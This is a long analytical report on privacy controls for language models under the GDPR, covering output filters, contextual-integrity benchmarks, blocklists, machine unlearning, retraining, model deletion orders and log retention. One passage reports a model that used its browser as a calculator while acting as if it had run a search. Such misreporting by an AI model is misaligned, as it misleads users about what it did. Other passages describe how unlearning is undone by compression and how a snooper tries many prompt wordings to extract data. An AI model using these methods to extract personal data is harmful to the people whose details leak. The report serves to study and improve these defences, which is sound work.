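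Another kind of filter uses a small model to label names, addresses and numbers based on the words around them. One example is the OpenAI Privacy Filter, which developers can use on training text. It missed few telephone numbers that followed a clue to what they were, but it missed most of those without one. A chatbot's answers usually contain such a clue, as in "Her number is", so the filter should catch most numbers in them. Tables are an exception, because in a table of 40 people and their details, the heading "Phone" may be hundreds of tokens away from the last number.

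The filter's recall also varies widely between languages, so an operator that tests it only in English doesn't know how well it works in other languages.

The false positive rate, the share of harmless text that a filter wrongly blocks, matters more for outputs than for training data. Masking a product's launch date in a training set removes one fact among billions, but masking it in an email announcing the launch makes the email useless. OpenAI's internal masking tool wrongly flagged 3 to 6 per cent of harmless text. Since most answers contain no private data, most of what an output filter with that error rate flagged could be harmless.

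A third kind of filter is a second language model that reads both the user's prompt and the answer. It can catch disclosures that a filter reading only the answer would miss. If a user asks whether the vicar's eldest daughter was arrested and the chatbot answers "Yes", the answer alone contains no name, number or mention of a crime.

This second model can estimate the probability, p, that an answer discloses something it should not. Let H be the harm of letting such an answer through and L the loss from blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

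p × H > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (H + L)

If an operator considers a leaked home address 19 times as bad as a needless refusal, it should block an output when the probability of a leak exceeds 5 per cent. If it considers a leaked birthday four times as bad, it should block above 20 per cent. The GDPR gives no figures for these harms, but an operator that wrote down its own would give an authority specific figures to examine. The rule also needs an accurate estimate of the probability, and Zhou and colleagues' comparisons of prompts showed that models do not always judge privacy accurately.

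The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) suggests a filter for memorised text called MEMFREE decoding. Before the model adds a token, the software checks whether the last several tokens would then match a passage in the training data. If so, it makes the model choose another token.

A filter that blocks word-for-word copying prevents a model from reproducing a village newsletter, but does little to protect an address in it. If the filter looks for matching runs of ten tokens, a six-token address can appear in a new sentence without triggering it. Matching shorter runs would catch the address but also block many ordinary phrases. According to the title of the paper that the EDPS cites for the technique, preventing word-for-word copying "Gives a False Sense of Privacy".

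### One address, four answers

Suppose the woman from the newsletter lives at 14 Mill Lane. Whether her address is necessary depends on the purpose and on who receives it, but the string "14 Mill Lane" is the same each time.

| Who gives out the address | Who receives it | Why | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's assistant | The courier | To deliver her parcel | Yes |
| The same assistant | Another customer | To explain a delivery mix-up | No |
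| A public chatbot | A stranger | He asked where she lives | No |
| A public chatbot | A friend who typed the address in | To lay out a letter to her | Yes |

A filter that blocks every address fails in the first and last cases, and one that allows every address fails in the other two. Software can fix the last case by comparing the answer with the prompt and allowing details the user supplied. It can tell the first two apart if the login shows whether the reader is a courier or a customer. It has the least reliable information about the reader in the public chatbot case, because a stranger can claim to be a courier.

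The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy in 2004, called contextual integrity, that fits these cases. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how models protect information that concerns several people, summarises the theory as treating privacy as a matter of whether information flows in line with the social norms of its setting. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), one widely used test describes a flow by five things, which are the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence. When a patient tells her doctor about a lump, the doctor may tell a specialist, but passing the same information to the patient's employer would break the norms of medicine.

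Data minimisation takes the controller's purpose as given and limits the data to what that purpose requires, whereas contextual integrity is a test of whether the flow of information is acceptable at all. A parish magazine that congratulates a man on turning 80 breaks no norm of village life, though the greeting would work without his age. An insurer that wants to price policies precisely might well need the posts from a cancer support group, but the people who wrote them would be appalled. A filter built on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity would therefore enforce part of data minimisation, along with rules about fairness that the GDPR sets out elsewhere.

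### Whether models can judge the setting

PrivacyLens (2024), the test with five elements, has 493 scenarios taken from regulations, crowdsourced norms and earlier research. The model receives the results of an agent's earlier steps, such as a calendar and emails, and has to write the final message. IDP-Bench reports that leading models of the time leaked private information in over 25 per cent of interactions. The models could often state the relevant norm but still broke it when carrying out a user's instructions, a gap that *PrivacyAlign* (2026) also highlights.

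More capable models have not solved the problem. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) cites a test of workplace agents in which neither larger models nor longer reasoning was enough, and the AgentCIScope tests found frequent leaks in recent models. *Privacy Conductor* also notes that models' judgements about norms change with small variations. A filter that relies on those judgements may block an answer one day and allow a nearly identical one the next, which is hard to defend before an authority.

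Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) point out in *MuPPET* that group chats make the judgement harder, because a disclosure reaches every member at once and has to suit all of them. If a detail has a 95 per cent chance of suiting each of six members, and the chances are independent, it has only a 74 per cent chance of suiting all six. The office assistant that emailed six people about a hospital appointment was in this position, and should have written for whichever of them was entitled to know the least.

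An operator can also damage a model's judgement by accident. *Privacy Collapse* found that fine-tuning on harmless material can break a model's sense of what to keep private. A firm that adapts a model to its own trade therefore cannot rely on the developer's published safety scores and needs to run the privacy tests again.

According to *PrivacyAlign*, existing tests mostly check whether strings or attributes from a predetermined list appear in the output. If the list contains "chemotherapy" and the agent writes that the employee will lose her hair by June, a check for matching strings counts no leak. Published leak rates may therefore be too low. Filters miss such leaks for the same reason. Models from the past two years can also serve as judges in these tests. They would catch the remark about hair, but using them again raises the question of how far to trust a model's judgement.

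There is no agreed list of norms for a model to apply. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) observes that developers of such systems tend to take fixed norms from legal codes, surveys or their own judgement. Laws don't always match what people in a setting expect, and a survey of individual preferences can miss a group's shared interest in a norm. Patients, for instance, benefit from medical confidentiality even if many of them would not mind a particular disclosure. PrivaCI-Bench, a 2025 test, avoids part of the problem by using judges' rulings in real cases as the right answers, but courts rarely rule on everyday disclosures such as mentioning a colleague's holiday.

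Training models to reason about contextual integrity reduces inappropriate disclosures, but *Privacy Conductor* objects that the model still makes the decision. It proposes that ordinary software enforce the norms instead, when a system retrieves documents. Most access systems grant permission according to a person's role, such as nurse or accountant, and their rules don't include the terms on which information may be shared. *Privacy Conductor* includes those terms explicitly in its rules. A hospital could then let a nurse's AI assistant fetch a record for treatment but withhold the same record when the nurse is writing a staff newsletter.

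This suits organisations that know their staff, documents and purposes. A public chatbot has no such records about its users. The rule also applies only in the retrieval system, so it doesn't cover an address the model has memorised.

### What happens to the text that a filter blocks

A filter stops a disclosure but does not undo the processing that produced the text. On a strict reading of Article 5(1)(c), a provider that generates a stranger's diagnosis and then discards it has already processed data it did not need. Reasoning models add to the problem because they write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, and a filter that checks only the final answer leaves any personal data in that chain untouched.

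Filters are still useful, although the objection is correct. The woman at 14 Mill Lane is in far more danger from a stranger who learns her address than from a server that holds it for half a second. A filter limits the accessibility of data, as Article 25(2) requires, but the controller has to limit the amount and the storage time separately. The controller can delete blocked answers instead of logging them, or log only the type of data and the time. It should also find out why the model produced the address. Otherwise the filter may hide a fault in the training data that the developer could correct in the next model.

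A filter that scans every conversation also processes personal data, and a better filter may need more of it. To decide whether a user should receive an address, it would need information about who the user is and what the address is for. Asking users of a public chatbot to prove that they are couriers with a delivery to make would mean collecting identity documents from millions of people to withhold a few addresses. For public services, a crude rule against giving out private home addresses is usually less intrusive. Filters that consider who the recipient is are better suited to workplaces, where the operator already knows who its users are.

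### Lawful information about public figures

A filter that blocks personal information about everyone also protects people whose conduct is a matter of public interest. A voter is entitled to know whether a minister has a criminal conviction, for example, but a broad filter would remove the answer because conviction data is among the most heavily protected kinds. Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and information, so a provider cannot assume that blocking is always the safe option.

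The same conflict arose in the Canadian investigation of ChatGPT. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners accepted that prompts and answers may count as expression under Canada's constitution, and that limits on ChatGPT may also limit its users' freedom. Three of the four offices took that freedom into account when they weighed OpenAI's needs against people's privacy. They still found that OpenAI had breached privacy law, so freedom of expression did not excuse it from protecting private individuals.

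Published rates of needless refusal are low. They are at most 1.54 per cent in Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models while handling harmful ones more safely. These figures cover many kinds of sensitive but legitimate requests, and Sonnet 5's increase came mostly from questions about explosives, so they give little idea of how often a model withholds a politician's record. A provider that adds a privacy filter should test for this directly, with questions about public figures that the system ought to answer.

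Overblocking is mostly a problem for filters that block names. A filter can treat types of detail differently, as OpenAI does when it blocks a single false claim about a well-known person and lets ChatGPT answer other questions. Such a filter would block a minister's home address and her children's school but allow her convictions, votes and speeches. It would not need to decide exactly who counts as a public figure, since hardly any legitimate answer needs even a minister's home address.

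The line between public and private figures is harder to draw for people who are public in only one respect, such as a head teacher in a local dispute or a man who once won a lottery. OpenAI's Wikipedia test for public figures would treat the head teacher as private even when parents ask about the dispute. A filter that allows convictions for public figures may also let a chatbot confuse people who share a name. If a councillor called Anna Martin has a conviction for fraud, the chatbot could attribute it to a teacher of the same name in the next town. When the question doesn't make clear which of them the user means, the system should ask before mentioning the conviction.

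## Acting after the output: monitoring, blocking, deletion and retraining

Filters and refusals let some disclosures through, so an operator also needs ways to act after an answer has reached someone. The operator first has to find the faulty answers. It can then block the information, try to remove it from the model, or replace the model.

### Finding the answers that went wrong

An operator can read a sample of answers or have software scan all of them. Sampling works for common faults. If an AI office assistant reveals the reason for someone's absence in 2 per cent of its emails, a reviewer who reads 200 emails will see about four cases.

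Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and one in a million contains a private person's address. A reviewer who reads 10,000 random answers has about a 1 per cent chance of finding even one of that day's 1,000 leaks. For a 95 per cent chance, reviewers would have to read about three million answers.

Software can scan every answer, but it raises false alarms. Suppose a service gives about a billion answers a day and 1,000 of them contain leaks. A scanner that catches 95 per cent of the leaks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless answers will flag 950 leaks and about ten million harmless answers a day. A slower, more accurate model could recheck the flagged answers. If it wrongly kept the flag on one harmless answer in a thousand, reviewers would still face about 10,000 harmless answers a day, with up to 950 leaks mixed in.

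Even a careful reviewer will miss some faults. A stranger could not have known from ChatGPT's answer about the Norwegian man that the murders were invented. The man himself knew at once, but people rarely see what a chatbot tells others about them.

### Blocking a name or a detail on request

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes what OpenAI does when people discover personal information about themselves in ChatGPT's answers and complain. When someone requests a correction, the company verifies that the information relates to them, confirms that the model produced it, and decides case by case what to do. If it cannot correct the error, it adds the person's verified details to a blocklist, which keeps those details out of ChatGPT's answers. When someone requests deletion, it uses the blocklist and also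 filters the information out of future training runs.

The effect of a block depends largely on how its entry is worded. Suppose Anna Martin, the teacher, wants OpenAI to block the rumour that she drinks. An entry for her name alone would also stop ChatGPT from discussing Councillor Anna Martin's fraud conviction. An entry that combines the name with "drinks" would still allow that discussion but would miss "Ms Martin likes her wine". Adding the teacher's village and school would distinguish her from others with her name, but only in conversations that mention those details, and OpenAI would have to store more about her.

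The list is sensitive, since it records what people most want to hide. A company can store a scrambled version of each entry, called a hash, and compare it with hashes of the details in an answer. An ordinary hash protects a telephone number poorly, because a computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and look for the match, so the company would need to mix in a secret key.

OpenAI's demand for a direct and unique link, such as an email address, does not work for people with common names. Article 11 of the GDPR suggests a more generous approach. The EDPB explains in its web scraping draft that a controller need not collect extra data just to identify somebody, but that the person's rights apply again if she supplies details that identify her. Anna Martin could send a link to the forum post and proof that she teaches at the school it mentions.

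The proof of identity a company requires could also depend on which detail it is asked to block. It could block addresses and telephone numbers on a simple request, since the public loses almost nothing if an impostor gets a private address blocked. It could demand proof for anything the public might need, such as the councillor's conviction, which voters are entitled to know about. OpenAI can now block single details about public figures, so the same rule could work for them.

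OpenAI can also correct an error by making the model more likely to search the web when someone asks about the person. This suits a footballer who has changed clubs, but a search about a private person may return the source of the error, such as a forum post that started a rumour.

A blocklist leaves the information in the weights. Privacy World, a law firm's blog, argues that such measures should not help a developer to justify training under legitimate interests, because they hide the data without reducing the intrusion. This seems too strict for a model that stays on the developer's servers, since a memorised address that no user can extract does little harm, but it is right about a model whose weights the developer has published.

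### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning changes a model's weights. The developer chooses the text to forget, such as every page that gives the address 14 Mill Lane, and adjusts the weights to remove what the model learned from that text. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also requires that the model's overall performance not suffer significantly.

One common method runs pre-training in reverse on the text to forget. The software adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

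(average error on text to keep) − λ × (average error on text to forget)

The error is the same −ln(p) as in pre-training, and λ sets the strength of the unlearning. If the model gave the next digit of a telephone number a probability of 0.9, unlearning might reduce it to 0.01. The first term preserves the model's other abilities. Without it, the model would soon lose its grammar along with the number, because both depend on the same weights.

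Other methods train the model on examples that teach it to avoid certain answers, much like refusal training. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method that alters the numbers the model computes internally when it processes text it is meant to forget. The method in *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) finds the small part of the network that produces a fact and edits only that part.

Researchers usually test unlearning by prompting the model. MUSE, a test based on news articles and books, measures whether the model can still recite a passage and whether it can answer questions about it. *Forgetting That Sticks* criticises the standard practice of running these tests only once, immediately after unlearning and on the uncompressed model.

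To save memory, many operators compress a model before they use it. They round each weight, often stored in 16 bits, to one of the 16 values that four bits can represent. *Forgetting That Sticks* estimates that in a model with eight billion weights, unlearning moves each weight by about 0.000001, while the rounded values lie about 0.00084 apart. If the weights are spread evenly between those values, only about one in 840 will round to a different value than it would have without unlearning.

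*Forgetting That Sticks* found that, with every reverse-training method it tested, knowledge returned when the model was compressed. It cites earlier research that recovered up to 83 per cent of supposedly forgotten knowledge this way, and *QUAIL* (2026) reports more than 80 per cent in some settings. This can happen even if the person compressing the model isn't trying to recover anything.

Researchers have since made forgetting more durable. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) freezes the original weights and concentrates the unlearning in a small set of added ones, where the changes are large enough to survive rounding. *KUDA* reports that its results on MUSE after compression stayed close to those before it, although compression to four bits reduced general ability somewhat. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via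 Margin Self-Correction* (2026) held up well on books, but on news its score for answering questions about the forgotten text rose by 9.43 points to 28.80 after compression, an increase of about half. The same paper observes that compression is one of the easiest attacks, so a model that survives it may still fail against a determined attacker.

These tests concern books, news and hazardous scientific knowledge. An address raises further problems, because the developer has to find every page that gives it, and the model may retain the address if one page is missed. If the model refuses to give the address of the woman at 14 Mill Lane, she cannot tell from the refusal whether the model still contains it.

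The AI Act contains no right to erasure, and the EDPB asks operators only to consider unlearning if it becomes reliable, so *Forgetting That Sticks* overstates the law when it describes unlearning as legally required under the GDPR and the AI Act. OpenAI told the Canadian offices that unlearning is not currently feasible, because training adjusts billions of weights over repeated runs and the models store no copies of the information. That explains why there is no record to delete, but OpenAI would not need a blocklist if its models could not reproduce the information.

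### Training again without the data

The surest method is to remove the text and train a new model from scratch. The new weights then contain nothing from the page, provided the developer removed every copy and did not build the new model on the old one. OpenAI told the Canadian offices that it did not use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as a base for its current models. A developer would also have to avoid training the new model on the old one's answers, which could contain the address.

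Retraining is also the most expensive method. The EDPB's draft mentions retraining but doesn't estimate its cost, which depends on how many requests one training run can serve. A developer that retrained a large model for every request would never finish. It could instead collect requests and apply them to its next model at very little extra cost, though people would have to wait for that model. OpenAI retired GPT-4 in April 2025, about two years after releasing it, so someone who complained early might have relied on the blocklist for most of that time.

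Retraining is practical for small adaptations. The energy supplier that fine-tuned a chatbot on 20,000 emails could delete one customer's emails and repeat the fine-tuning, possibly overnight. A company that expects deletion requests has a good reason to keep personal data out of pre-training and add any it needs during fine-tuning.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can also require a company to destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, first did so in 2019, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica illegally collected Facebook users' data. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes the order as covering "any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from the data.

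In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, agreed to a 90-day deadline for deleting models it had built on users' photos. The FTC had accused it of switching on face recognition automatically for most users and of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. CyberScoop also lists cases against a diet app for children and against Amazon's Ring, which had to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

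The FTC has since become more reluctant to order such deletions. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as calling them "the more extreme measures", though he ruled nothing out. On the same day, 30 March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no payment or deletion.

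Clarifai deleted the three million photos anyway, along with the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* adds that nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing and that it certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. That was about 12 years after it received the photos, so the deletion could not undo any benefit the company had already drawn from the models.

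Everalbum had built its models on the photos at issue, so deleting both made sense. But one unlawfully scraped page is a tiny part of the trillions of words used to train a language model, and millions of people may rely on the model for other things. *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) argues that deletion orders against such models would often be disproportionate, and gives The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI as an example. The argument is weaker where a regulator objects to the whole collection, as the Canadian offices did with OpenAI's scraped data.

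European authorities have this power too. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 accepts that they may order a developer to erase a model if that is proportionate. Even if they rarely do so, the risk of losing a model that took months to train gives developers a strong reason to check their data before training.

### The logs that monitoring needs

An operator cannot review conversations it has not kept, and conversations are themselves personal data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has warned that ChatGPT logs often run to more than 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords. An operator that stores every conversation in case one contains a leak will probably hold far more personal data than its model ever discloses.

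The usual compromise is to keep text for a limited period. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. For businesses that build on its models, it removes prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days. Some of these businesses have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never logs their text. Their controls have to work before an answer is delivered, because there is nothing to review afterwards.

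Keeping logs for only a short period can disadvantage the people mentioned in a chatbot's answers. Suppose a woman learns that a chatbot gave her address to somebody six weeks earlier. The operator can ask the model the same question again, but if the operator has deleted the log, it cannot find out who received the answer.

An operator can monitor answers while storing less personal data by keeping findings instead of text. Software could check each answer on delivery and record only the type of personal detail it finds, the language and the date. If it counts 40 home addresses in Hausa answers in a week and two in English ones, engineers know where the filter is failing without anyone storing an address. The counts don't show whether those addresses belonged to private people or to shops, so reviewers still need a small sample of full answers, which the operator can delete after a few days.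 Replacing account names with codes protects the users in that sample but does little for the people they write about.

Human review also risks exposing users' private conversations. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

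### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A court can order a company to keep logs it would otherwise delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They wanted the logs as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to stop deleting output logs and to store separately any it would normally have erased. The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that people had a legal right to have erased, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

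OpenAI protested that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but a district judge upheld it in June (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*). The two sides then negotiated an agreement, which Judge Wang approved on 9 October. It ended the general duty as of 26 September 2025, kept a narrower duty for certain accounts, and excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI still had to store other users' data from April to September 2025. The period probably starts in April because chats deleted in the middle of that month were still within their 30-day retention period when the judge issued the order.

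The order did not affect customers with zero retention agreements, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI stored ordinary users' logs and had only promised to delete them, and a court could suspend that deletion.

The court also made OpenAI hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), Judge Wang held that OpenAI had not shown how this put users' privacy at risk, given the removal of those details and a protective order. In a motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say the company delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per chat. They say the judge called the data "unusable" and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January.

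A regulator checking masked logs for leaks could run into the same difficulty, because the masking hides the details it needs to see. If each address were replaced with the label "ADDRESS", the regulator could at least count the addresses, but it could not tell whose they were.

The motion also alleges that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May order and had to replace more than a million of the 20 million as a result. It alleges that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs when it already held 78 million de-identified chats that it could search. OpenAI had earlier replied that the publishers misdescribed its datasets. The company did not immediately comment when the publishers filed the motion on 9 July 2026, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

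These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. If they are true, privacy regulators should be wary of a company that says it cannot search its logs for leaks. The Canadian offices relied heavily on OpenAI's written answers and on interviews with its employees, so they would have found such a statement hard to check.

### When a later correction is good enough

Blocking works best when the harm grows with repetition. The rumour about Anna Martin hurts her more with each parent who hears it, so a block after the first complaint may prevent most of the damage. Blocking helps less when a chatbot gives a woman's address to a violent former partner, because the first answer does the harm. The office email about the hospital appointment falls between these cases. The employer can delete it from six mailboxes by lunchtime, but colleagues who have read it will remember it.

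False information is easier to repair than true information, because an operator can tell the people who received it that it was wrong. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller to pass corrections on to recipients unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The operator needs its logs to identify those recipients, so deleting the logs early protects users but makes it harder to correct false claims about people like the Norwegian man.

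None of these remedies works well for open-weight models, because the developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a new version that no longer reveals the address, but people can keep using the old one. Many people who run models on their own computers compress them, and compressing the new version may bring the address back. The new version can also help a snooper, who can ask both versions the same questions. If only the old one answers, the developer has probably removed something.

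Defenders of later controls reply that these are valuable mainly because they improve the earlier ones. A complaint about one answer leads to a block that acts before every future answer. If monitoring shows that most leaked telephone numbers appear in tables, engineers can adjust the filter for tables. OpenAI removes blocked information from its next training run, and it developed its masking tool while the Canadian offices were investigating the company. On this view, an operator that never looked at its outputs would also have poor controls before delivery.

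This is a good reason to monitor, but it doesn't justify releasing a system with faults that testing would have found. The Canadian offices considered it a failure of accountability that OpenAI launched ChatGPT without measuring its accuracy about people, then corrected systemic problems as they came to light. That approach harms the people in the first faulty answers, many of whom never learn that the answers exist.

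## Controls before and after the output compared on one example

This section applies each control to the same leaks at an invented housing association, with illustrative figures. Tenants log in and ask an AI assistant about rent, repairs and tenancy rules, and it handles 100,000 conversations a month. Without any controls, 2 per cent of them, or 2,000, would reveal another person's details.

### An output filter and limits on access

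The association starts with an output filter that has a recall of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Each month the filter stops 1,900 of the 2,000 leaks and misses 100. It also blocks 980 of the 98,000 harmless answers, so about a third of its blocks are false alarms.

Until now the assistant has searched the whole tenancy database. The association limits it to the logged-in tenant's records, which prevents 80 per cent of the leaks before the model writes anything. The other 400 come from tenants' own files, which may contain a neighbour's noise complaint or a previous occupant's name. The filter stops 380 of these and misses 20. It also blocks 996 of the 99,600 harmless answers, so almost three-quarters of its blocks are now false alarms, although the filter has not changed.

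| Controls in place | Leaks that reach tenants | Harmless answers blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Filter only | 100 | 980 | 66% |
| Access limits only | 400 | 0 | – |
| Both | 20 | 996 | 28% |

The filter allows fewer leaks than the access limits. But with only a filter, the assistant still opens neighbours' files and writes answers about them, which is processing the association doesn't need. The access limits stop this processing without blocking any harmless answers, though they may hinder a daughter who manages her father's tenancy.

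Once the limits are in place, the filter blocks 2.6 harmless answers for every leak it stops, up from about 0.5 before. It is still worth having if a leak is more than 2.6 times as bad as a needless block, and few tenants would dispute that it is. Staff could also check the 1,376 blocked answers, about 46 a day, and release the harmless ones, so that a false alarm would only delay an answer.

The figure of 20 is probably optimistic. It assumes that the filter catches the remaining leaks as reliably as the original ones, but a neighbour's name in a tenant's own file looks as if it belongs there. If recall on these cases were 80 per cent, the filter would miss 80 leaks. A false positive rate of 1 per cent may be optimistic too. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that checks agents' actions against GDPR rules. The monitor made no errors when it recognised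 every type of data correctly, but its false positive rate rose to as much as 16 per cent with 10 per cent noise in that recognition. At that rate the association would block nearly 16,000 harmless answers a month.

### What monitoring and complaints can repair

If staff read 500 random conversations a month, they have about a 10 per cent chance of finding any of the 20 remaining leaks. They would probably find more if tenants had a button for reporting wrong answers. Suppose tenants report five leaks, and staff trace all five to old noise complaints scanned into the wrong files. Removing the scans also prevents seven leaks that nobody reported, so eight leaks remain the next month.

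The repair does not help the woman in flat 12, whose neighbour now knows she complained about him. The association can only warn her and offer her a move.

She may never find out, and her neighbour has little reason to report the answer, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of leaks. Drug safety has a similar problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, treats the rate of reported side effects as only a rough proxy for how often they occur. Patients and doctors under-report them, while publicity or lawsuits can cause a surge in reports. If tenants' complaints fall by half, the assistant may have improved, or tenants may have stopped bothering to complain.

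If the association keeps every conversation for monitoring, it stores 5,000 conversations for each of the 20 leaks. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, makes the related point in *Probabilistic methods and GDPR compliance* that routinely adding one age-check method on top of another usually means processing too much data.

Some records are too dangerous to expose to the assistant even with these controls, such as the new address of a tenant whom the association has moved away from a violent partner. The EDPS advises EU institutions that they must find a different solution if they cannot reduce an AI system's risks by reasonable means. The association could keep those files out of the assistant's reach and have staff answer questions about them.

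### What a clean test proves

Suppose the association runs 3,000 test conversations before launch and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is r, the chance of a clean result in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

If 3,000 tests produce no leaks, the association can be 95 per cent confident that the leak rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. At 100,000 conversations a month, that rate would mean 100 leaks. The filter misses 100 leaks on its own, so the clean test cannot show that the access limits added anything to it.

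To bring the bound down to 20 leaks a month, the association would need 15,000 clean tests. But a system that leaks 20 times in 100,000 conversations has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 15,000 tests without a leak. If the association instead ran 20,000 tests and found four leaks, it could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 0.046 per cent, or 46 leaks a month. A regulator should prefer that result to the clean run of 3,000 because it is more informative, even though four leaks look worse to the public than none.

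Testing on this scale is practical for a narrow tool. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents in simulated conversations, 100 of which take less than ten minutes. At that speed, 20,000 would take about a day and a half. But Nubank replaces tools that change or store data with stand-ins that return artificial answers, so the tests don't cover the real systems behind those tools. The association could not use stand-ins for its tenancy database, because it needs to test whether the real database ever returns a neighbour's file.

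The tests also have to be independent, and 30 questions reworded 100 times each are not 3,000 independent tests. If the software that marks the answers detects only half of the leaks, a clean result is consistent with a leak rate of up to 0.2 per cent, rather than 0.1.

### Why the bound fails for snoopers and new uses

The bound applies only to questions like those in the test. If the test questions came from ordinary tenants, the bound is a poor guide to what happens when a man tries 500 wordings to find out who reported him, because he keeps the wordings that bring him closer. Developers can search for such wordings, which is called red teaming, but this doesn't show how often ordinary users would use them.

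*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) aims to find both an example of a failure and its rate. The software generates random prompts by a fixed recipe, keeps those whose answers come closest to the failure, makes variations of them, and repeats. To get the rate, it multiplies the shares of prompts that pass each stage. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages and a fifth of the last group fail outright, the failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02 per cent. The method needed as few as 200 prompts.

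Eshra and colleagues tested the method on answers that were far too long or repeated themselves, which are easy to score by degree. A privacy version would need a scale for how close an answer comes to a disclosure. They warn that their rates apply to prompts from their recipe and do not estimate how often failures occur in real use. The same limit applies to benchmarks. ActuIA, a trade news site, reported that the foundation Aithos had scored AI models on more than 3,000 scenarios about the GDPR and the AI Act in May 2026 and found that no leading model complied acceptably. Those scores do not estimate how often a model would leak data when tenants ask about their boilers.

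The access limits are much less vulnerable to this problem, because the woman's file stays closed however a request is worded. The association can prove this by checking the permissions, without estimating how tenants talk.

Uses also change, sometimes because the operator changes the system. If the association connects the assistant to its repair contractors' notes in June, a test run in January will not have covered them. OpenAI has measured how well tests predict later behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, had an unreleased model write the next answer, and counted the faults. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared the predictions with what happened after release.

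Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a fault where the model used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the live one, and changes in what users asked mattered less. If the test system had matched the live one perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The association should therefore worry about an unrealistic copy of its database at least as much as about seasonal changes in tenants' questions. Williams and colleagues do not claim that their forecasts would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as being linked to the contractors' notes.

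The method works best with recent private conversations, so better evidence of privacy requires keeping more personal data. Predictions based on WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's own data. Masking hides the details that a privacy test looks for, so the association could instead put invented tenants into both the old questions and a copy of the database. It could then delete the original questions.

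### Test results as proof of compliance

Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to demonstrate compliance, but the regulation names no failure rate or confidence level that would be enough. The closest ruling from the EU's highest court, the CJEU, is *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), which concerns data security. In 2019 hackers published data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency, and one of them sued. The Court held that a leak does not by itself prove that the agency's protections were inadequate, because the GDPR aims to reduce such risks, not eliminate them. But the agency, rather than the person suing, has to prove that its protections were appropriate.

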